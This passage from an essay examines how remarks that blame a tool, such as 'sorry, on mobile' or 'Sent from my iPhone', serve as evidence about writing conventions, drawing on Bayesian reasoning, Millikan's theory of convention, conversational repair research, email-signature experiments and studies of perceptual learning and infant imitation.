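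Suppose, again with invented numbers, that 20% of the writers on a forum prefer blocks, that 30% of posts go through an editor that removes the breaks, and that the two are unrelated. A post comes out as a block if its writer prefers blocks or the editor removes its breaks, so 1 − (0.8 × 0.7), or 44%, of posts are blocks. People who prefer blocks wrote 0.20/0.44, or about 45%, of those posts, so a reader who sees a block should raise the probability that its writer prefers blocks from 20% to about 45%.

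Now the reader learns that the editor removed the breaks. The post would have come out as a block whatever the writer preferred, so the block is no longer evidence of that preference, and the probability goes back to 20%.

Learning that the editor removed the breaks lowers the probability that the writer prefers blocks of text to 20%, but no further, because it only cancels the evidence that the block seemed to provide. An apology lowers it further because it suggests that the writer dislikes blocks. Suppose that, among people whose breaks disappeared, 10% of those who don't prefer blocks apologise, compared with 1% of those who do. An apology then lowers the probability from 20% to about 2%.

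If the site logged which editor each writer used, a researcher could get from 45% back to 20% without any help from the writer. To get to 2%, the researcher needs some sign of what the writer thinks of the result, such as a disowning remark.

### From one post to a way of writing

An excuse applies to one post by one writer. Someone studying how people write wants to know about features in general, such as unbroken blocks of text or lower case, but the same feature can be an accident in one text and a style in another.

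The philosopher Ruth Millikan (2021), in *Proper Function and Convention in Speech Acts*, uses an example about mourning to separate a convention from a person's reasons for acting. Black is the conventional colour for mourners, but if Susan turns up in black, it doesn't follow that she did something conventional. She may just own a lot of black clothes. And if she tells us that she wore black because everything else was in the wash, it doesn't follow that black is unconventional at funerals.

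Lower case works the same way. One person types without capitals because the shift key is broken, and apologizes for it. Another has switched off automatic capitals because they look stiff. The two messages may be identical, but the first writer's apology is no evidence that the second also had a broken key. Millikan also points out that one shape can belong to more than one convention, as when people raise a hand to vote and also to ask to speak. Leaving the full stop off a text message and leaving it off a headline may be just as unrelated.

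An excuse like "sorry, on mobile" implies both "my phone did this" and "this is a fault." The first is about one text, and it applies to other texts only as far as the same tool treated them in the same way. The second is more general, because standards apply to kinds of thing. If a missing paragraph break is a fault in this post, it should also be a fault in the next long post on the same forum, unless the two posts differ in some relevant way.

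An excuse is evidence of what one writer thinks the standard is for a particular sort of text and a particular set of readers. As Austin says, we expect very different amounts of care in different cases. The same person might apologise for lower case in an email to a client and use it all evening with friends. Standards were just as local among nineteenth-century Polish newspapers, each of which had its own spelling. To conclude that "English writers think lower case is wrong", we would need excuses from many settings, and we would have to check that people in those settings weren't also defending lower case as a choice.

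A single sincere justification is enough to show that a feature can be a style, because the person who gives it has adopted the feature as one. Excuses can't show that a feature is never a style, however many people make them.

### Accidents that catch on

So far, "the tool did it" has counted as a reason to doubt that a pattern is a convention. Millikan's theory of convention seriously challenges this. In *Language Conventions Made Simple*, Millikan describes what she calls natural conventions as patterns that people reproduce and that spread partly through the weight of precedent, not only because they work better than the alternatives would.

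Millikan calls an act a reproduction if its shape depends on the shape of earlier acts, so that if they had been different, it would have been different to match. People may imitate the earlier acts directly, or someone may train them. People also hand down skills this way, but a skill is not a convention if its shape is simply what the job requires. She treats the techniques of rival schools of violin playing as a borderline case, because they differ slightly in musical effect but accomplish much the same thing.

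This list leaves out much that other philosophers would include. According to Millikan, people can follow a convention without knowing it. For example, conversational distance varies between cultures, and we learn it as a skill because the other person moves if we stand at the wrong distance. She also holds that a convention needs neither general conformity nor disapproval of those who depart from it. Many tennis players wear white by convention in circles where nobody minds if they don't. Matczak (2022), in *Ruth G. Millikan's Conventionalism and Law*, adds two contrasts with David Lewis. Millikan's definition doesn't mention people's preferences, while Lewis's depends on them, and for Millikan any rules of convention describe a pattern without prescribing it.

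If Millikan is right, "I didn't choose this" doesn't show that a feature is unconventional, since people follow many conventions without choosing to. Her account also doesn't require the first instance of a convention to be deliberate, so a convention could begin with a software fault.

Suppose a forum's first text editor removed every paragraph break, so the early members all posted blocks of text, and some apologised. Newcomers took the blocks for the local style and copied them, and they kept writing that way after the site replaced the editor. Millikan's test distinguishes the two groups, although their posts look alike. The newcomers would have written paragraphs if the earlier posts had contained them, whereas the early members' posts would have been blocks regardless, because of the editor. An early "sorry, the site ate my paragraphs" would have been true, but it would not have shown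 that blocks could never be the convention on that forum.

Where a pattern came from and what standing it has now are separate questions. When a writer blames the tool, the blame is evidence about where the pattern came from, but only in that text. The apology is evidence about the pattern's standing, since it suggests that at least one member of the group thought, on that day, that a block of text without paragraph breaks was something to be sorry for. Once such blocks had caught on, we would expect fewer apologies and perhaps a few complaints about people who used paragraphs. An apology should therefore be cited with its date, and old apologies shouldn't be used to decide what members think now.

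This saves the argument about norms, but the argument about conventions is weaker, and how much weaker depends on whose definition we use. On Lewis's definition, people who follow a convention prefer to follow it as long as others do. An apology for a block suggests that the writer has no such preference, so it counts against blocks being a convention. On Millikan's definition, people can reproduce a pattern while deploring it. Someone might pick up "should of" from other people's messages, use it for years and be embarrassed each time a friend objects. Their apologies would be good evidence of a norm against "should of" but very little evidence that it isn't spreading by precedent.

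Her explanation also applies to the remark itself. Scott and Lyman say that cultures standardise their accounts, so that people come to expect certain ones in certain situations, and "sorry, on mobile" looks like a set phrase. Some people may put it at the top of a post because other posts begin that way, before they have written anything that could go wrong. A set phrase is weaker evidence about the particular post and its writer. It is probably still evidence about the forum, since a stock apology for bad formatting is unlikely to become popular where nobody ever objected to bad formatting. But people might keep using the phrase out of politeness long after the members had stopped caring about paragraphs.

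## How common and how reliable such remarks are

In the invented example of posts without paragraph breaks, 10% of the writers whose breaks the tool had removed said so. This is the remark's coverage, the share of tool-made instances of a feature that carry one. Of the 43 remarks, 40 were right, which gives a precision, the share of remarks that blame the tool correctly, of about 93%. If R means that the writer made the remark and T that the tool produced the feature, coverage is P(R | T) and precision is P(T | R). Relying on real remarks would require real figures for both, and nobody seems to have published them for "sorry, on mobile".

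### Why a simple count would not do

Dividing the number of "on mobile" apologies on a forum by the number of posts written on phones would give the share of phone posts that contain an apology, which is neither coverage nor precision. The apologies are easy to search for, but the number of phone posts is harder to get, since a site may log the device but readers don't usually see it.

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that people write 600 long posts on phones and that 12 of these, or 2%, open with an apology for the formatting. Someone then checks all 600 and finds that the editor spoiled the formatting of 80, including 8 of the 12 with apologies. Coverage is then 8 out of 80, or 10%, and precision is 8 out of 12, or 67%. The other four writers apologised for posts that came out fine, or for blocks they had typed on purpose. A search would give only the 2%, because measuring coverage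 and precision requires somebody who knows what the editor did to each post.

*Conversational repairs on Reddit* is the closest thing to a count of such remarks on that site, but it covers a different kind, in which one user prompts another to clear up a problem in something they wrote. These prompts appeared in all 25 English-language communities studied, but the users often left the problem unresolved. If writers often fail to resolve a problem after a reader points it out, they probably leave many more alone when nobody asks.

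### What writers fix and what they leave

Conversation analysts, who study recorded talk in detail, use "repair" for the ways people deal with trouble in speaking, hearing or understanding. In *The Preference for Self-Correction in the Organization of Repair in Conversation* (1977), Schegloff, Jefferson and Sacks chose that word over "correction" because people also repair talk that has nothing wrong with it. One of their speakers starts to say "the bell r-" and changes it to "the doorbell rang". An Avon saleswoman calls a single perfume "the newest fragrances" and continues without correcting herself. So we can't conclude from a repair that there was a mistake, or from the lack of one that the speaker would defend the wording. They also found that speakers correct themselves far more often than other people correct them.

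Readers don't see most of the corrections people make while typing. Schönfeldt and Golato (2003), in *Repair in chats*, studied a German web chat and could not observe these changes. Meredith (2014), in *Chatting Online*, captured them by asking students to record their own screens. Four women supplied 75 Facebook chats with 33 friends, about 38 hours in all, and 47 of the chats came with a screen recording. Meredith and Stokoe (2014), in *Repair*, reported on the same research and distinguished visible repair, which both people can see, from "message construction repair", which only the writer sees.

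The hidden changes went well beyond spelling. A student whom Meredith calls Isla did correct "knackerd" before sending it, but in the same chat she also began a message with "speak t", which may have been the start of a goodbye, deleted it, tried "let me know when", deleted that too, and sent "you training tuesday?", which was all her friend saw. On another occasion Isla wrote a whole teasing message about a friend's night out, deleted it and sent "oh dar", which she then corrected to "oh dear".

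Most visible repairs to sent messages corrected slips. One friend congratulated a runner on "a ew pb" (personal best) and then sent "new", but Isla's "wait wait wait" had arrived in between. People left other slips uncorrected, such as Isla's "what was i gonna sya". Meredith suggests that people may leave an error alone if it doesn't threaten understanding.

Another student, Katie, sent "i have free accomadation!" and then added "thats really not how its spelt", without correcting the spelling or blaming anything. Her remark is good evidence that she holds to a standard for spelling, but a search for excuses would miss it.

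The recordings also show that someone who sees only the finished chat could easily mistake a choice for an accident. Isla once typed "alll", deleted some letters and sent "aaallways", having decided which part of the word to stretch. In the log alone, the extra letters might look like the result of holding a key down too long.

All 47 screen recordings came from just two of the students, who were chatting with friends on computers. The recordings can show what kinds of repair occur, but they are poor evidence of how often people in general make repairs, and they provide little evidence about phone keyboards that autocorrect.

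Players of the online game World of Warcraft routinely marked corrections with an asterisk, while none of the visible corrections Meredith discusses carried one. Collister (2010), in *-repair in Online Discourse*, collected over 500,000 lines of the game's chat between 2007 and 2010. In a typical correction, a player wrote "when i run ot" and two seconds later "out*". Some players put the asterisk before the word, and a few used a caret (^) instead. Meredith attributes the difference to crowded chats, where other people's messages can come between an error and its correction, so players may need a mark that two friends can do without.

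Collister's players used the asterisk to correct typing slips, to change "throw" to "threw", and in one case to repost an offer to buy some gloves because the first version had left out the price. The asterisk is a good guide to where the error is, because the correction nearly always came in the next message. Occasionally it came after another player had asked "what", but Collister had no clear case of a later one. Anyone matching corrections to errors would therefore rarely have to look back more than a line or two.

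A correction shows only that the person who wrote it knows the standard, so researchers would have to check whether that person also made the mistake. One player had spent nearly an hour advertising for people to join a raid when he announced that he had "GOT A HOLE BUNCH!!" Half a minute later, somebody else replied "*whole". Collister takes most corrections of other people's mistakes as gentle teasing.

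How well people know each other may also matter. Jang, Murata and colleagues surveyed 22 people about the typos they send to their partners, and found that those who felt closer were less likely to correct them (a correlation of −0.4). With so few people, a rough 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.7 to just above zero, so the effect could be large or nonexistent. Needham and Schwarz reached a similar conclusion from text messages, where people adjusted their corrections to the social setting and to how serious they thought the misunderstanding was.

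Coverage is probably low for remarks that blame autocorrect, because the writer has to miss the error before sending the message, notice it afterwards, think it worth correcting, and then mention the software as well as the right word. Suppose that texters notice half of the tool-made errors they have sent, correct half of those they notice, and blame the software in a tenth of their corrections. Coverage would be 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.1, or 2.5% of the errors sent. These rates are made up, but they show that coverage can be low even when no single step is very unlikely.

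The errors that people remark on are also unlikely to be typical. They will tend to be those that spoiled the meaning or embarrassed the writer, in messages to people whose opinion the writer worries about, so a collection of autocorrect complaints would contain many rude words and very few swapped prepositions.

### When the blame is wrong

To check whether a writer blamed autocorrect fairly, a researcher would need a record of what the writer tapped and what the keyboard changed it to. Komninos and colleagues recorded a month of everyday typing, but on a keyboard that didn't autocorrect. Without such a record, a researcher can sometimes judge from the error itself. Since "tjis" is not a word, someone who writes "tjis, damn autocorrect" probably made the typo themselves, and the software failed to correct it.

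If an error is a real word, the text may give no hint of its cause. In a comment on Language Log's 2023 blog post *E-mail etiquette*, a reader called Warren says he changed his phone's signature to "sent mobilely" to warn people that his emails may contain extra typos "do to autocorrupt". He may have written "do" for "due" as a joke, by accident, or because software changed it, and the comment would look the same in each case.

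People also apologise when nothing is wrong. ZeroBounce, a company that checks email addresses, ranked the apologies and softening phrases in more than 1.6 million emails. Many concerned late replies, but the list also included "sorry to ask" and "sorry to disturb you", which people put before reasonable requests. ZeroBounce notes that people use some of the phrases to acknowledge an actual mistake or delay, while others seem almost automatic. "Sorry for formatting" at the top of a tidy post may be automatic too.

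Signatures can also mislead because a sender may keep one for an unstated reason. In *Intention vs. Effect*, Belshaw (2010) describes leaving "Sent from my iPhone" on his emails so that people would understand why he hadn't written a longer reply. He came to think that the line might look like boasting, or suggest that the reader wasn't worth more of his time. So he replaced it with a link to a website explaining a policy of answering emails in five sentences or fewer where possible.

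Belshaw's replies could stay as short as before, but he no longer gave the phone as the reason. In Austin's terms, he had replaced an excuse with a justification. The change casts some doubt on the excuse, since someone who is happy to write only five sentences at a desk was perhaps never held back by the phone. If so, a researcher who believed the old signature would have wrongly attributed his preference for short replies to the phone.

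People can also type the line without owning the device. In *Baby Reindeer*, a Netflix drama about a stalker, Martha signs her emails this way although she has no iPhone. LADbible points out that she sometimes gets only as far as "iphon". Mail programs don't misspell their own signatures, so the error shows that she types the line herself. A drama doesn't show how many real people do the same, but it suggests a way to check. Default signatures should match each other character for character, so any variation is a sign that a person typed or edited the line.

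A careful forger would copy a sign-off like "Sent from my iPhone" exactly. Rythm's *The 'Sent From a Mobile Device' Sign-Off Phishing Pattern* claims that criminals add it to fraudulent emails because it excuses the emails' flaws. That is plausible, but the source is an unsigned post on a security vendor's blog, and such vendors benefit from making threats sound common.

There is better evidence that criminals forge other kinds of signature. Microsoft (2026) describes an invoice fraud in which the attackers posed as a company's chief executive, using a signature with the executive's name and email address. Directly below it, they added professional-looking material presented as a forwarded message. A device line would be easier to fake than either, since it is the same for everybody, so the forger doesn't need to research the victim.

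If fraudsters do use the line, it is almost always false in their mail, because no phone caused the bad grammar. Still, they would have reason to add it only if they expected readers to know and accept the excuse.

### When everyone is on a phone

Even honest remarks can lose their value as evidence when circumstances change, so anyone using them to measure norms would have to recalibrate every few years.

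A remark that mentions a phone is informative only if the reader wouldn't have assumed one anyway. If 10% of emails come from phones, learning that a particular email did raises the probability of a phone by a factor of ten. If 80% do, it raises the probability by a factor of only 1.25. People had noticed this by 2010. A blog post from that year by the software company SAP describes the iPhone signature as a "small apology-by-way-of-explanation" for a reply that would sound rushed and be full of typos. The signature also implied that the sender would write a better reply on returning to the office. According to the post, Craig Roth, an analyst at the research firm Gartner, joked under the title "Not Sent From My iPhone" that emails written at a desk were now the ones that needed a label.

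Who sends the line has changed too. According to Writing Skills, a training company, the default signature was still very common in 2012 because many people didn't know how to change it, but most people now do. Lubin says in *Why you should turn off your mobile email signature* that many users have replaced it with something original, and MEL Magazine mentions people who keep it and add an explanation. In a survey by the tutoring company Preply, which Language Log reports, just over half of respondents wanted people to stop using "Sent from my iPhone", and 65% objected to "Sent from my phone, please excuse typos".

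As people who care about such things delete the line, those who still send it are increasingly people who like it, have never opened the settings, or don't mind what anyone thinks. The mix of people sending the unedited line today therefore differs from the mix in 2008, so a researcher could not safely use old emails to estimate what the line implies in new ones.

Forum apologies that blame the tool can become less reliable even if writers don't change their habits. Suppose writers blame the tool for 10% of the unbroken blocks of text it caused and 0.5% of those they chose. If the site repairs its editor so that the tool causes only 5% of the blocks instead of 40%, then 1,000 blocks include 50 caused by the tool, which produce 5 remarks, and 950 chosen by writers, which produce about 5 more. Precision, the share of these remarks that are true, falls from 93% to 51%. If the tool's share drops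 to 1%, precision is about 17%.

Habits probably change, since newcomers may copy "sorry, on mobile" as a set phrase. If they do, the apology has itself become a convention by Millikan's definition, perhaps one that shows good manners towards the reader.

Researchers could test whether "sorry, on mobile" has become a ritual by comparing how often it appears above badly formatted phone posts and above well formatted ones. If it is ten times as common above the bad ones, it still carries information about the post. If the rates are equal, it has become a ritual. Some careful writers complicate the test a little because they apologise before checking and fixing their formatting, so their apologies will look like ritual ones.

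### Blaming the chatbot

Chatbots that draft or rearrange text give writers something new to blame. "The chatbot formatted this" disowns headings, bullet points or bold type. It works like "sorry, on mobile" but is harder to interpret, because the chatbot may also have chosen the words. A phone keyboard changes a word here and there, so a reader can assume that the rest of the message is the writer's own. When a writer blames a chatbot, the reader has to guess how much of the message the writer is disowning.

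A writer who says "the dashes are mine" is claiming a feature as a choice, rather than disowning it, because readers might attribute it to a machine. Like a justification for lower case, the remark, if true, shows that at least one person uses the feature as a matter of style. But a sincere writer can be wrong. Someone who typed two hyphens may not have noticed that the phone joined them into a dash, so the dash came from a different tool than the one readers suspected.

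Writers also have different incentives for blaming autocorrect and for admitting they used a chatbot. Blaming autocorrect carries almost no risk and usually helps the writer. Admitting to chatbot use hurts a writer's standing among readers who think less of chatbot text, so the admission is fairly believable there, but a denial is weak evidence because a writer who had used one would also deny it. Among readers who don't mind, the admission becomes an easy excuse. The same sentence could therefore have high precision on one forum and low precision on another.

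Nobody seems to have counted these remarks or checked them against a record of how the writer produced the text. Meredith's method of recording the screen could provide such a record, showing whether a writer typed a dash, pasted it in with a paragraph from a chatbot, or typed two hyphens and let the software join them.

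## What people do with a pattern blamed on an outside cause

Readers who see "sorry, on mobile" above a block of text in a forum post can't check whether the phone is to blame, so they have to decide for themselves what to make of the apology. They may think better of the writer than they would have without it. Newcomers still learning how people write on the forum may also choose not to imitate the formatting.

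Whether a newcomer forgives a pattern doesn't determine whether they copy it. They might forgive the poster and then write in unbroken blocks of text too, or think the poster lazy and take care to use paragraphs. Psychologists have tested forgiveness with emails much like real ones. The best experiments on copying involve odd pronunciations and infants with toys, so applying them to text takes more care.

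### Blaming the person or the circumstances

Attribution theory, a branch of social psychology, is about how people explain what others do. Suppose David sends an email containing "yuo". A dispositional explanation refers to something about David, such as carelessness, while a situational one refers to his circumstances, such as a tiny keyboard. In the early 1970s the psychologist Harold Kelley proposed the discounting principle, which holds that people give an explanation less weight when they know of another plausible one. This is the psychological counterpart of explaining away, but people don't necessarily discount by the amount that Bayes' rule requires.

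People often make too little allowance for an outside cause, a tendency that psychologists call the fundamental attribution error. Morgan's (2012) master's thesis, *Attributions in Mobile Computer-Mediated Communication*, describes a classic 1967 demonstration by Jones and Harris. People who read essays in favour of Fidel Castro judged the writers to be pro-Castro, even when they knew the writers had been told which side to take. Knowing this only roughly halved the gap between their ratings of pro-Castro and anti-Castro writers.

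Email probably makes the error worse, because the reader can't hear the sender's tone of voice or the children screaming in the background. A line such as "Sent from my iPhone" restores a little of that information.

### Forgiving the writer

Two experiments from 2012 had different results. In one, Caleb Carr and Chad Stefaniak showed 111 students emails containing errors. Some of the emails ended with "Sent from my iPhone". Grammatical errors made the sender seem less professional, but less so when the email had that signature. LADbible later wrote that the sign-off can "drastically improve your image", but one experiment of this size is weak support for that claim.

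Carr and Stefaniak based their prediction on warranting theory, according to which readers trust information about a person more if that person couldn't easily have manipulated it. Readers should therefore trust a line added by the mail program more than an apology the sender typed. People can type the line themselves, as Martha does in *Baby Reindeer*, but few readers are likely to suspect this.

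Morgan recruited 239 native English speakers in the United States through Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay, and paid them 15 cents each. They all read a 161-word email in which Luis Hagan asks a colleague he has never met, David Hanson, to arrange a meeting. Each participant then read one of eight versions of David's reply, which varied in length (7 or 37 words), whether it contained misspellings, and whether it ended with "Sent from my iPhone". The long reply added no substance to the short one; for example, it said "Let's meet in your office" instead of "Your office". The short misspelled reply had one typing error and the long one had five, so about one word in seven was wrong in both. Participants then rated David on scales from 1 to 5 without being able to look back at the emails.

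Participants who saw the signature were much more inclined to agree that David had used a smartphone (4.10 against 3.10), so they had noticed it. They also thought he had found it harder to type, rating the ease of typing at 3.16, compared with 3.38 among those who didn't see the line. This small difference was no longer statistically significant once Morgan took account of how much the participants used smartphones themselves.

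Recognising David's difficulty did not make them kinder to him. The table shows how many points each fault took off his average rating.

| Rating of David | Fault | Penalty without the signature | Penalty with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intelligence | Misspellings | 0.32 | 0.41 |
| Conscientiousness | Misspellings | 0.47 | 0.53 |
| Agreeableness | Brevity | 0.59 | 0.42 |
| Extraversion | Brevity | 0.48 | 0.45 |

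Misspellings lowered David's ratings slightly more when the signature was there, though chance could easily account for differences this small. Brevity lowered his agreeableness score a little less with the signature, because the signature reduced the long, polite reply's score from 3.70 to 3.54. The short reply scored about the same either way, 3.11 without the signature and 3.12 with it.

### How far the two experiments disagree

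Morgan reports that the experiment had a 97% chance of detecting a "medium" effect, but a medium effect is very large for a change in a penalty. Here it means a change of about 0.6 points. Misspellings lowered David's intelligence rating by only 0.32 points, so even a signature that removed the whole penalty would have had a smaller effect than that.

A rough calculation from Morgan's means and standard deviations suggests that the experiment had about an even chance of detecting an effect if the signature had removed the intelligence penalty completely, and about a one in six chance if it had halved the penalty. For conscientiousness, the chance of detecting a complete removal was about three in four. The 95% confidence interval for the change in the intelligence penalty runs from a fall of about 0.2 points to a rise of about 0.4, so the data are compatible with the signature having removed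 more than half of the penalty or having increased it.

Carr and Stefaniak had fewer than half as many participants. If they divided them evenly between emails with and without errors, and with and without the signature, each combination had about 28 readers. When a small experiment produces a significant result, it tends to overestimate the effect, because a smaller estimate would often not have reached significance. The true benefit of the signature is therefore probably smaller than they measured. Both sets of results are consistent with a modest benefit, or with no benefit if the earlier finding was luck.

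The experiments also measured different judgments. The students in Carr and Stefaniak's experiment judged the sender's professionalism, in material about finding work after graduation, while Morgan's participants judged lasting traits such as intelligence. A reader could easily find an email sent from a phone professional enough and still doubt the sender's intelligence.

The kind of error may also matter. The two experiments suggest that a phone is a better excuse for bad grammar than for typing errors, though one might expect the reverse. A possible reason is that Morgan's errors were obvious non-words such as "yuo", which an iPhone with autocorrect switched on would usually have changed to "you". A reader who knows this has some reason to blame David. A wrong but real word is much more like what autocorrect leaves behind. This explanation is a guess, since neither experiment compared non-words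 with wrong real words.

### Why a foreign writer gets more sympathy

Vignovic and Thompson (2010) had earlier found that readers excused language errors in an email when they learned that the sender came from a foreign culture, though they didn't excuse brevity. The errors were ones that a spell-checker would miss, such as "back round" for "background".

Morgan offers several explanations for the difference. A foreign background may be more noticeable than a short line at the foot of a message. An earlier experiment by Smith and Miller found that the prominence of the circumstances matters, especially after a delay, and Morgan's participants were rating David from memory. Readers may also think that someone who typed "yuo" on a phone could have caught the error by rereading the message, whereas someone writing in a second language may not know that "back round" is wrong.

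If preventability is what counts, that would also explain why neither cue excused brevity, since someone who is on a phone or was raised abroad can still add "Looking forward to meeting you". It would fit Austin's remark that most excuses only reduce the blame. Morgan suggests testing preventability but did not measure it.

Another possibility is that "Sent from my iPhone" is too subtle a hint, because it only mentions a device and readers must work out why that matters. Morgan proposes trying a line in which the writer explicitly asks readers to excuse any brevity or typos, which would fully count as a disowning remark. Both of the 2012 experiments tested a default signature, so their results may not apply to writers who blame the tool outright. An explicit line could backfire, though, since most people in the survey quoted by Language Log objected to one.

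Morgan also cautions that the participants were judging a stranger, in an exchange addressed to someone else. Friends who have read dozens of David's emails already know whether he can spell, and one "yuo" from a phone is unlikely to change their minds.

Readers' experience with smartphones affects what they infer from the signature. Morgan expected it to suggest that David was busy or distracted, but on average it did not (3.26 with the signature, 3.31 without). Participants with little such experience thought David had more demands on his attention when they saw the line, while experienced users thought he had fewer. Most readers today are experienced users, so old results may be a poor guide to how they would react. David Austern, a psychologist quoted by NYU Langone, says research shows readers are more forgiving of typos above the iPhone line, but adds that this may change as the technology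 does. Nobody appears to have repeated either experiment with present-day readers.

### Learning an odd pronunciation

Everyone in Morgan's experiment already knew how to spell "you", so they wouldn't pick up "yuo" from David. People who don't yet know what is normal might learn such a pattern. Researchers have studied this most closely in listeners getting used to an unfamiliar voice.

If a woman's "s" sounds a little like "sh", her "dinosaur" comes out close to "dinoshaur". Since "dinoshaur" isn't a word, listeners can tell she means "s". After hearing several such words, they call more of the in-between sounds "s" than they would have before when an experimenter plays them sounds that run gradually from "s" to "sh". Psychologists call this adjustment perceptual recalibration. It helps listeners if the woman always talks that way, but it would mislead them if the sound had a temporary cause,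 such as chewing gum.

In *First impressions and last resorts*, Kraljic, Samuel and Brennan (2008) tested whether listeners make this distinction. They paired odd pronunciations with videos in which the speaker held a pen either in her hand or in her mouth. The odd sounds were the same in both cases, but only listeners who saw the pen in her hand adjusted how they heard her speech. They concluded that listeners learn what is characteristic of a speaker, but not what they can attribute to a temporary cause.

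Listeners with nothing else to go on also took whatever they heard first as the speaker's normal way of talking, so odd pronunciations had no effect if they came after ordinary ones. The pen could override this first impression. If newcomers to a forum behave similarly, the first few posts they read will strongly shape what they take as normal there, and an apology in one of those posts will have more effect than the same apology a month later.

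In text, the explanation often comes after the mistake, as when someone sends a follow-up message saying "*their, stupid autocorrect". Liu and Jaeger (2018), in *Inferring causes during speech perception*, studied what listeners do while the cause of an odd pronunciation is still unclear. Across three experiments, listeners kept the information about the pronunciation without committing to a cause, then used it to adapt once later evidence settled the cause. A late explanation may therefore still affect what people learn, at least over the short span of an experiment.

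### When the cause isn't a pen

If listeners reason about causes, then causes other than a pen should also stop them from learning. *Talker-Specific Pronunciation or Speech Error* (Liu and Jaeger, 2019) tested tongue twisters, unusually fast speech and drunkenness in five experiments with a total of 960 participants.

In the first experiment, people listened to 24 four-word phrases and typed what they heard. Eight of the phrases contained an odd "s" or "sh". Some participants heard these sounds in tongue twisters, such as "passion mansion passive passion" with the "s" of "passive" shifted towards "sh". Others heard the same recording of "passive" in a phrase that is easy to say, "holler tamper passive holler". Anyone may stumble over a tongue twister, so an odd "s" there is weak evidence of how the speaker usually talks. Participants then heard sounds between "asi" and "ashi" and said which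 one they heard.

The tongue twister made no significant difference, and listeners recalibrated in both conditions. Liu and Jaeger tried again with only their most convincing tongue twisters, and then with recordings in which the speaker was audibly struggling. They also gave some participants an explanation beforehand, for example that the speaker was drunk. None of this significantly blocked recalibration.

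This failure is more informative than Morgan's because, by Liu and Jaeger's estimate, each experiment had about an 81% chance of detecting a blocking effect half as large as the one they had found with the pen. Still, in five of the six comparisons between groups, listeners with an excuse for the speaker recalibrated slightly less. If the excuses had no effect, this would happen by chance in at least five of six comparisons about 11% of the time. In unplanned further analyses, Liu and Jaeger found some weak support for a small effect.

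The drunk speaker is the case closest to a written remark, because participants knew of the cause only from a sentence. The result suggests that a line such as "on mobile" may not stop people from absorbing a pattern. But an explanation in words has worked for another kind of inference. When a speaker hesitates ("click on thee, uh, red..."), listeners tend to look towards an object that is hard to name, because they expect her to mean that one. Arnold, Kam and Tanenhaus found in 2007 that this tendency disappeared when they told listeners that the speaker had a condition that made it hard for her to name objects. So an explanation can change how people interpret a hesitation, but it seems to have little influence on how they adjust to a sound.

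Liu and Jaeger suggest that listeners may be very sensitive to how likely a cause is to produce exactly the sound they heard. A pen between the teeth visibly interferes with an "s", while alcohol might or might not. The same would apply to tools. For example, a phone is a believable cause of missing paragraph breaks but a poor explanation for an insulting tone.

### What the pen does

Psychologists disagree about why the pen has this effect. Kraljic and Samuel (2011) propose in *Perceptual learning evidence for contextually-specific representations* that listeners don't dismiss the odd sounds, but learn the pattern only for a speaker with a pen in her mouth. On this account, listeners store what they heard with the pen in her mouth separately from what they heard without it, and they don't draw on the pen memories in the later test because it uses sound alone.

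On the forum, this would be a newcomer who learns that people on phones write in blocks and people on computers use paragraphs. The newcomer wouldn't have dismissed the blocks as accidents, but would still write acceptable posts from a computer. The difference would show only when the newcomer posted from a phone, perhaps in a block because that is what phone posts look like.

Cummings, Karboga and colleagues, in *Compensation in audiovisual speech perception*, raise the possibility that learning plays little part. A pen in the speaker's mouth forces the lips to round and holds the jaw open, which should make an "s" sound more like "sh". If listeners allow for this as they listen, they will hear a sound between "s" and "sh" as an ordinary "s" that the pen has distorted. The speaker then doesn't seem to have an unusual "s", so listeners have nothing to learn about how the speaker talks.

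To check, the researchers dubbed sounds between "asi" and "ashi" onto videos of a woman with a pen in her mouth or in her hand. They ran the experiment three times with slightly different materials and analysed over 12,000 responses from 177 people. Each time, people were less likely to hear "ashi" when the pen was in her mouth. The odds that the effect ran in this direction were about 285 to 1, 12 to 1 and 17 to 1 in the three runs.

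In a further experiment, a black rectangle covered the woman's mouth while she made the sound. Listeners could still tell that the pen was in her mouth, but they couldn't see how it affected her lips. Listeners compensated for the pen only when they could see its effect on her mouth.

This makes the pen a less promising model for "sorry, on mobile". Forum readers never see a phone remove a paragraph break. They are like the viewers who faced the black rectangle, or worse off, since they have only the writer's word that there was a phone. They also cannot compensate as they read, because an excuse does not make a block of text look as though it has paragraphs. If newcomers do avoid copying the block, they must do so more deliberately than the listeners did.

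### "Woops!"

In one study of infants, the cue was itself a remark. Carpenter, Akhtar and Tomasello (1998), in *Fourteen- to 18-month-old infants differentially imitate intentional and accidental actions*, had 20 infants watch an adult produce interesting results with two-step actions on objects. The adult said "There!" after some actions, as if she had meant to do them, and "Woops!" after others. When the infants had a turn, they copied almost twice as many of the actions marked "There!" as of those marked "Woops!"

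"Woops!" is much like a disowning remark. The adult disowns her action immediately, in the same medium as most of what the infant hears from her, and the infant copies the action less often. But the infants still copied accidental actions about half as often as intentional ones. They may also have been responding to tone of voice rather than to the adult's intentions, since people say "Woops!" and "There!" in different tones.

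"Woops!" doesn't blame anything, but a 2002 experiment by Gergely, Bekkering and Király gave infants a visible outside cause. Fourteen-month-olds watched an adult switch on a lamp by touching it with her forehead. When her hands were free, 69% of the infants later used their own foreheads. When she was clutching a blanket around her shoulders, only 21% did, and the others mostly used their hands. The researchers argued that infants reason about constraints, and that these infants thought the woman must have had a reason to use her head when her hands were free, but no choice when they were full.

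Later experimenters have offered explanations that credit the infants with less reasoning. Paulus and colleagues argued in 2011 that the infants copied whatever their own bodies could manage. An infant who leans forward to touch a lamp with its head needs its hands on the table for support, and the adult with free hands had shown that posture. Beisert and colleagues argued in 2012 that the blanket had distracted the infants from the action. When the researchers changed how eye-catching the surroundings were in each condition, the infants did the opposite of what the reasoning account predicts.

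A difference between groups also doesn't show whether any one infant adjusts to circumstances. Gellén and Buttelmann (2017), who think infants do adapt what they imitate, pointed out that researchers had paid little attention to whether the same infant changes its response when the adult's constraints change. The "Woops!" study is more reliable evidence about disowning remarks than the other infant study, partly because it doesn't depend on a blanket.

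### From pens and lamps to paragraphs

The pen supplies a cause for the woman's "s" in the video, but she doesn't apologise for it, and nothing suggests that she thinks it wrong. "Woops!" expresses something like regret without giving a cause. "Sorry for the formatting, on mobile" does both, and no one seems to have tested that combination on learners. The experiments offer some hope that either a cause or an expression of regret could discourage copying by itself, although the evidence about causes has become harder to interpret since 2008.

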